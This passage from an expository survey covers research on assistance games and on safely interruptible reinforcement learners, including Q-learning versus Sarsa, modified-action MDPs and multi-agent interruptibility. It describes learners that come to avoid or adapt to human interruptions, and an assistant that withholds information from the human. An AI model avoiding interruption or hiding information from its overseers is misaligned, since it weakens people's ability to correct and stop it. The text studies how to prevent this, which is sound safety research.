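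They define a policy as interfering if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effects on states and rewards but gave the human more informative observations. Every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. The main idea of the proof is that the human could respond to a more informative policy by adding noise to her observations herself and acting as before, so the extra information can't lower the payoff. The rule about information therefore still holds, but only when applied to the assistant's whole policy.

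Interfering actions are never necessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it can freely send the human everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second condition usually holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. When the human knows the assistant's policy, interference makes her beliefs less certain but not inaccurate, so Emmons and colleagues don't call it deception.

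Two other incentives to interfere depend on how the human decides. One arises when she always chooses what is immediately best for her, because her choices may not reveal a preference that the assistant will need to know later. The assistant can make her choice more informative by changing how the options appear. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

The other arises when she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal odds. She can learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a summary. She chooses the better command with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in expected value between the two. With the summary, d is always 4, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, d is 1 half the time, when she often chooses wrongly,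 and she earns 3.86 on average. The optimal assistant therefore gives her the summary, which counts as interference even when one considers its whole policy.

This result depends heavily on how the human's errors are modeled. A human who was more likely to make mistakes when the manual was too long would also do better with the summary, but one who made mistakes at the same rate with both would earn the same amount from each. An assistant with the wrong model of these errors could hide information that the human would have used well.

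### Learning despite interruptions

The assistants discussed so far can consider why a human might stop them. A system that learns by trial and error may learn only that some of its actions lead to less reward when people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) looks for conditions under which such a system learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions.

In a simplified version of the warehouse example from "Safely Interruptible Agents", a robot chooses each morning between sorting boxes inside, which earns a reward of 0.6 and ends the day, and going out, which earns nothing yet. Once outside, it can carry in a box for a reward of 1 or return empty for 0. Each day is a separate episode with a discount factor of 0.9, so going out is worth 0.9 and is the better choice. But half the time it rains, and an operator makes the robot return empty. If the robot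 treats these interruptions as part of its task, going out is worth only 0.45, and it learns to stay inside.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. After history h, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θₜ × I(h), and its own policy π otherwise. I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θₜ is the probability that the agent then complies.

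The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θₜ approaching 1 for which π approaches optimal behaviour in the task without interruptions. The agent must achieve this even though it learns from a history that includes interruptions. The robot, for example, must learn to go out every morning even though the operator keeps bringing it back. A policy that maximises reward given the interruptions is generally not safely interruptible, because it may avoid situations in which they occur.

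The agent doesn't comply every time at first, since constant interruptions could prevent it from trying every action. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the agent complies at step t with probability θₜ = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Designers can choose a smaller c, but the agent then explores less.

Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions. The MDP must be finite, with every state reachable from every other, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Rewards must be bounded and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of a's value towards

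r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This target assumes that the agent will take the best action next, even if it actually takes a different one. When the operator makes the robot return empty, the robot learns that returning empty earns 0 but still values being outside at 1.

Sarsa is a similar method that uses the action the agent actually takes next:

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Half of those actions are now forced returns, so the estimate for going out approaches 0.45 and the robot stays inside. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. The learner draws the action a′ in its target from its own policy, even when an interruption makes it take a different action.

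Their definition applies to histories, so it doesn't require an MDP. It compares the agent with an optimal one in the situations the agent itself reaches, because some mistakes in general environments are permanent. They prove that even an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, although no computer could run such an agent.

Safe interruptibility differs from deference in how the agent uses the interruption. The robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because her decision gives it information about U. A safely interruptible learner ignores this information. If the operator brings the warehouse robot inside because the boxes are dangerous, but its reward doesn't reflect the danger, the robot will go out again the next morning.

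### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) explains the contrast by extending the MDP. A modified-action MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this probability equals π(a | s), but interruptions, safety constraints and faulty motors make the two differ. P_A may also depend on the whole policy, for instance if a supervisor inspects a network before letting it act.

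In an MDP, several ways of stating the learning problem have the same solutions. With modified actions, they no longer do.

| What the rule optimises | Effect of modifications | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward actually earned, as in evolution strategies | Adapts to them | Stays inside |
| Value if the best action comes next, as in Q-learning | Ignores them | Goes out |
| Value if the policy chooses the next action | Ignores them | Goes out |
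| Value of the next action that actually occurs, as in Sarsa | Adapts to them | Stays inside |

Langlois and Everitt prove that the second and third rules have the same solutions as the MDP without modifications. The resulting policy doesn't depend on P_A, so there is no response incentive on P_A. With the first rule, the agent can have an incentive to reach states where modifications reduce its return less, or to choose a policy that causes fewer modifications in the state it is in. The fourth rule can create the first of these incentives, but its equations don't always have a solution.

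Whether a learner ignores modifications depends on which next action it uses in its target. Earlier researchers had suggested that it depends on whether the method is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. The third rule is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. Suppose a damaged motor, rather than an operator, makes the robot return empty half the time. The rewards and probabilities are the same as before, but now the robot should stay inside. Q-learning would keep sending it out, because it can't distinguish an interruption it should ignore from damage it should take into account. The designer has to decide which modifications count as part of the task.

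The choice of rule also has to cover the whole training process. If developers trained many Q-learners and kept those that earned the most reward, this could favour robots that stay inside, much as selection favoured cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Interruptions and hidden states

The guarantee for Q-learning also depends on the agent seeing the state. Suppose a box earns 1 at the near end of the warehouse yard and 0.2 at the far end, and the two ends look identical to the robot. The robot arrives at the near end, and half the time an operator makes it walk to the far end, where it can choose again.

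Without interruptions, the robot learns that carrying in a box earns 1, so it goes out. With interruptions, half the boxes it carries come from the far end, and its estimate for carrying approaches 0.6. Going out then appears to be worth at most 0.54, so the robot stays inside, which earns 0.6. The learning rule is the same, but the interruptions have changed how often the robot is in each hidden state when it makes the same observation.

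A robot that remembered walking to the far end would not make this mistake, because it could infer its location from its history. Enlarging the state can therefore restore safe interruptibility here, as long as the robot has the memory to use the larger state.

### When several agents learn

Other learners create a similar problem, because an agent's reward depends partly on their behaviour. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver in front sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when the other car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so the second car can learn to follow too closely, even though nobody ever interrupts it. The driver in front then can't brake when he needs to.

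The original definition doesn't carry over to this case. It requires a learner to approach the optimal policy, but with several agents, one agent's optimal policy depends on the others' policies. Learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the requirement of optimality with one about each learning step. A system of learners has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for every pattern of interruptions:

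1. Some sequence of θₜ approaches 1 while still allowing the agents to try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current value estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities of an agent's next estimate don't depend on θₜ.

Whether learners meet the second condition depends on what they observe. A joint-action learner observes what every agent does and estimates a value for each combination of actions. An independent learner estimates values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

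Suppose two robots each choose aisle 0 or aisle 1, and each earns a reward of 1 if they choose the same aisle. Interruptions send the first robot to aisle 0 and the second to aisle 1. The second robot currently prefers aisle 1, but 20% of the time it chooses at random. Without interruptions, it enters aisle 0 10% of the time, so the first robot earns a reward on 10% of its visits to aisle 0. If interruptions affect the second robot 90% of the time, the first robot earns a reward on only 1% of those visits.

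If the first robot is an independent learner, it observes only that aisle 0 has become less rewarding, so it lowers its estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game like this to prove that independent Q-learners don't satisfy the definition, although Q-learning is safely interruptible for a single agent. A joint-action learner has separate estimates for "both in aisle 0" and "one in each". Interruptions change how often it updates each estimate but not what it learns from an update. Joint-action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral update rule. A rule is neutral if its updates don't depend on θₜ given the state, the joint action and the current estimates. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

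Independent learners can also satisfy the definition if they receive a signal after each step showing whether anyone was interrupted, and discard the steps on which someone was. The first robot then learns only from steps on which the second chose freely. Discarding data can introduce its own bias. For example, if interruptions occurred only after a robot reached one particular state, removing those steps would make that state appear unreachable. This can't happen in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, because the chance of an interruption depends on the state before the action and not on the result.

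The new definition is weaker than the original because it protects what the agents learn from each experience, but not which experiences they have. If a game has several equilibria, interruptions can still push the agents towards one of them by making some states and actions more common. A joint-action learner that chooses actions by predicting the other agents from their past behaviour will also take the other agents' interruptions into account. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that the second condition would then have to cover those predictions as well as the value estimates.

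Their theorems also assume that every agent sees the full state and keeps a table of values. They leave neural networks to future work, but expect that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions make common, and suggest training it more often on experiences gathered long after the last interruption.
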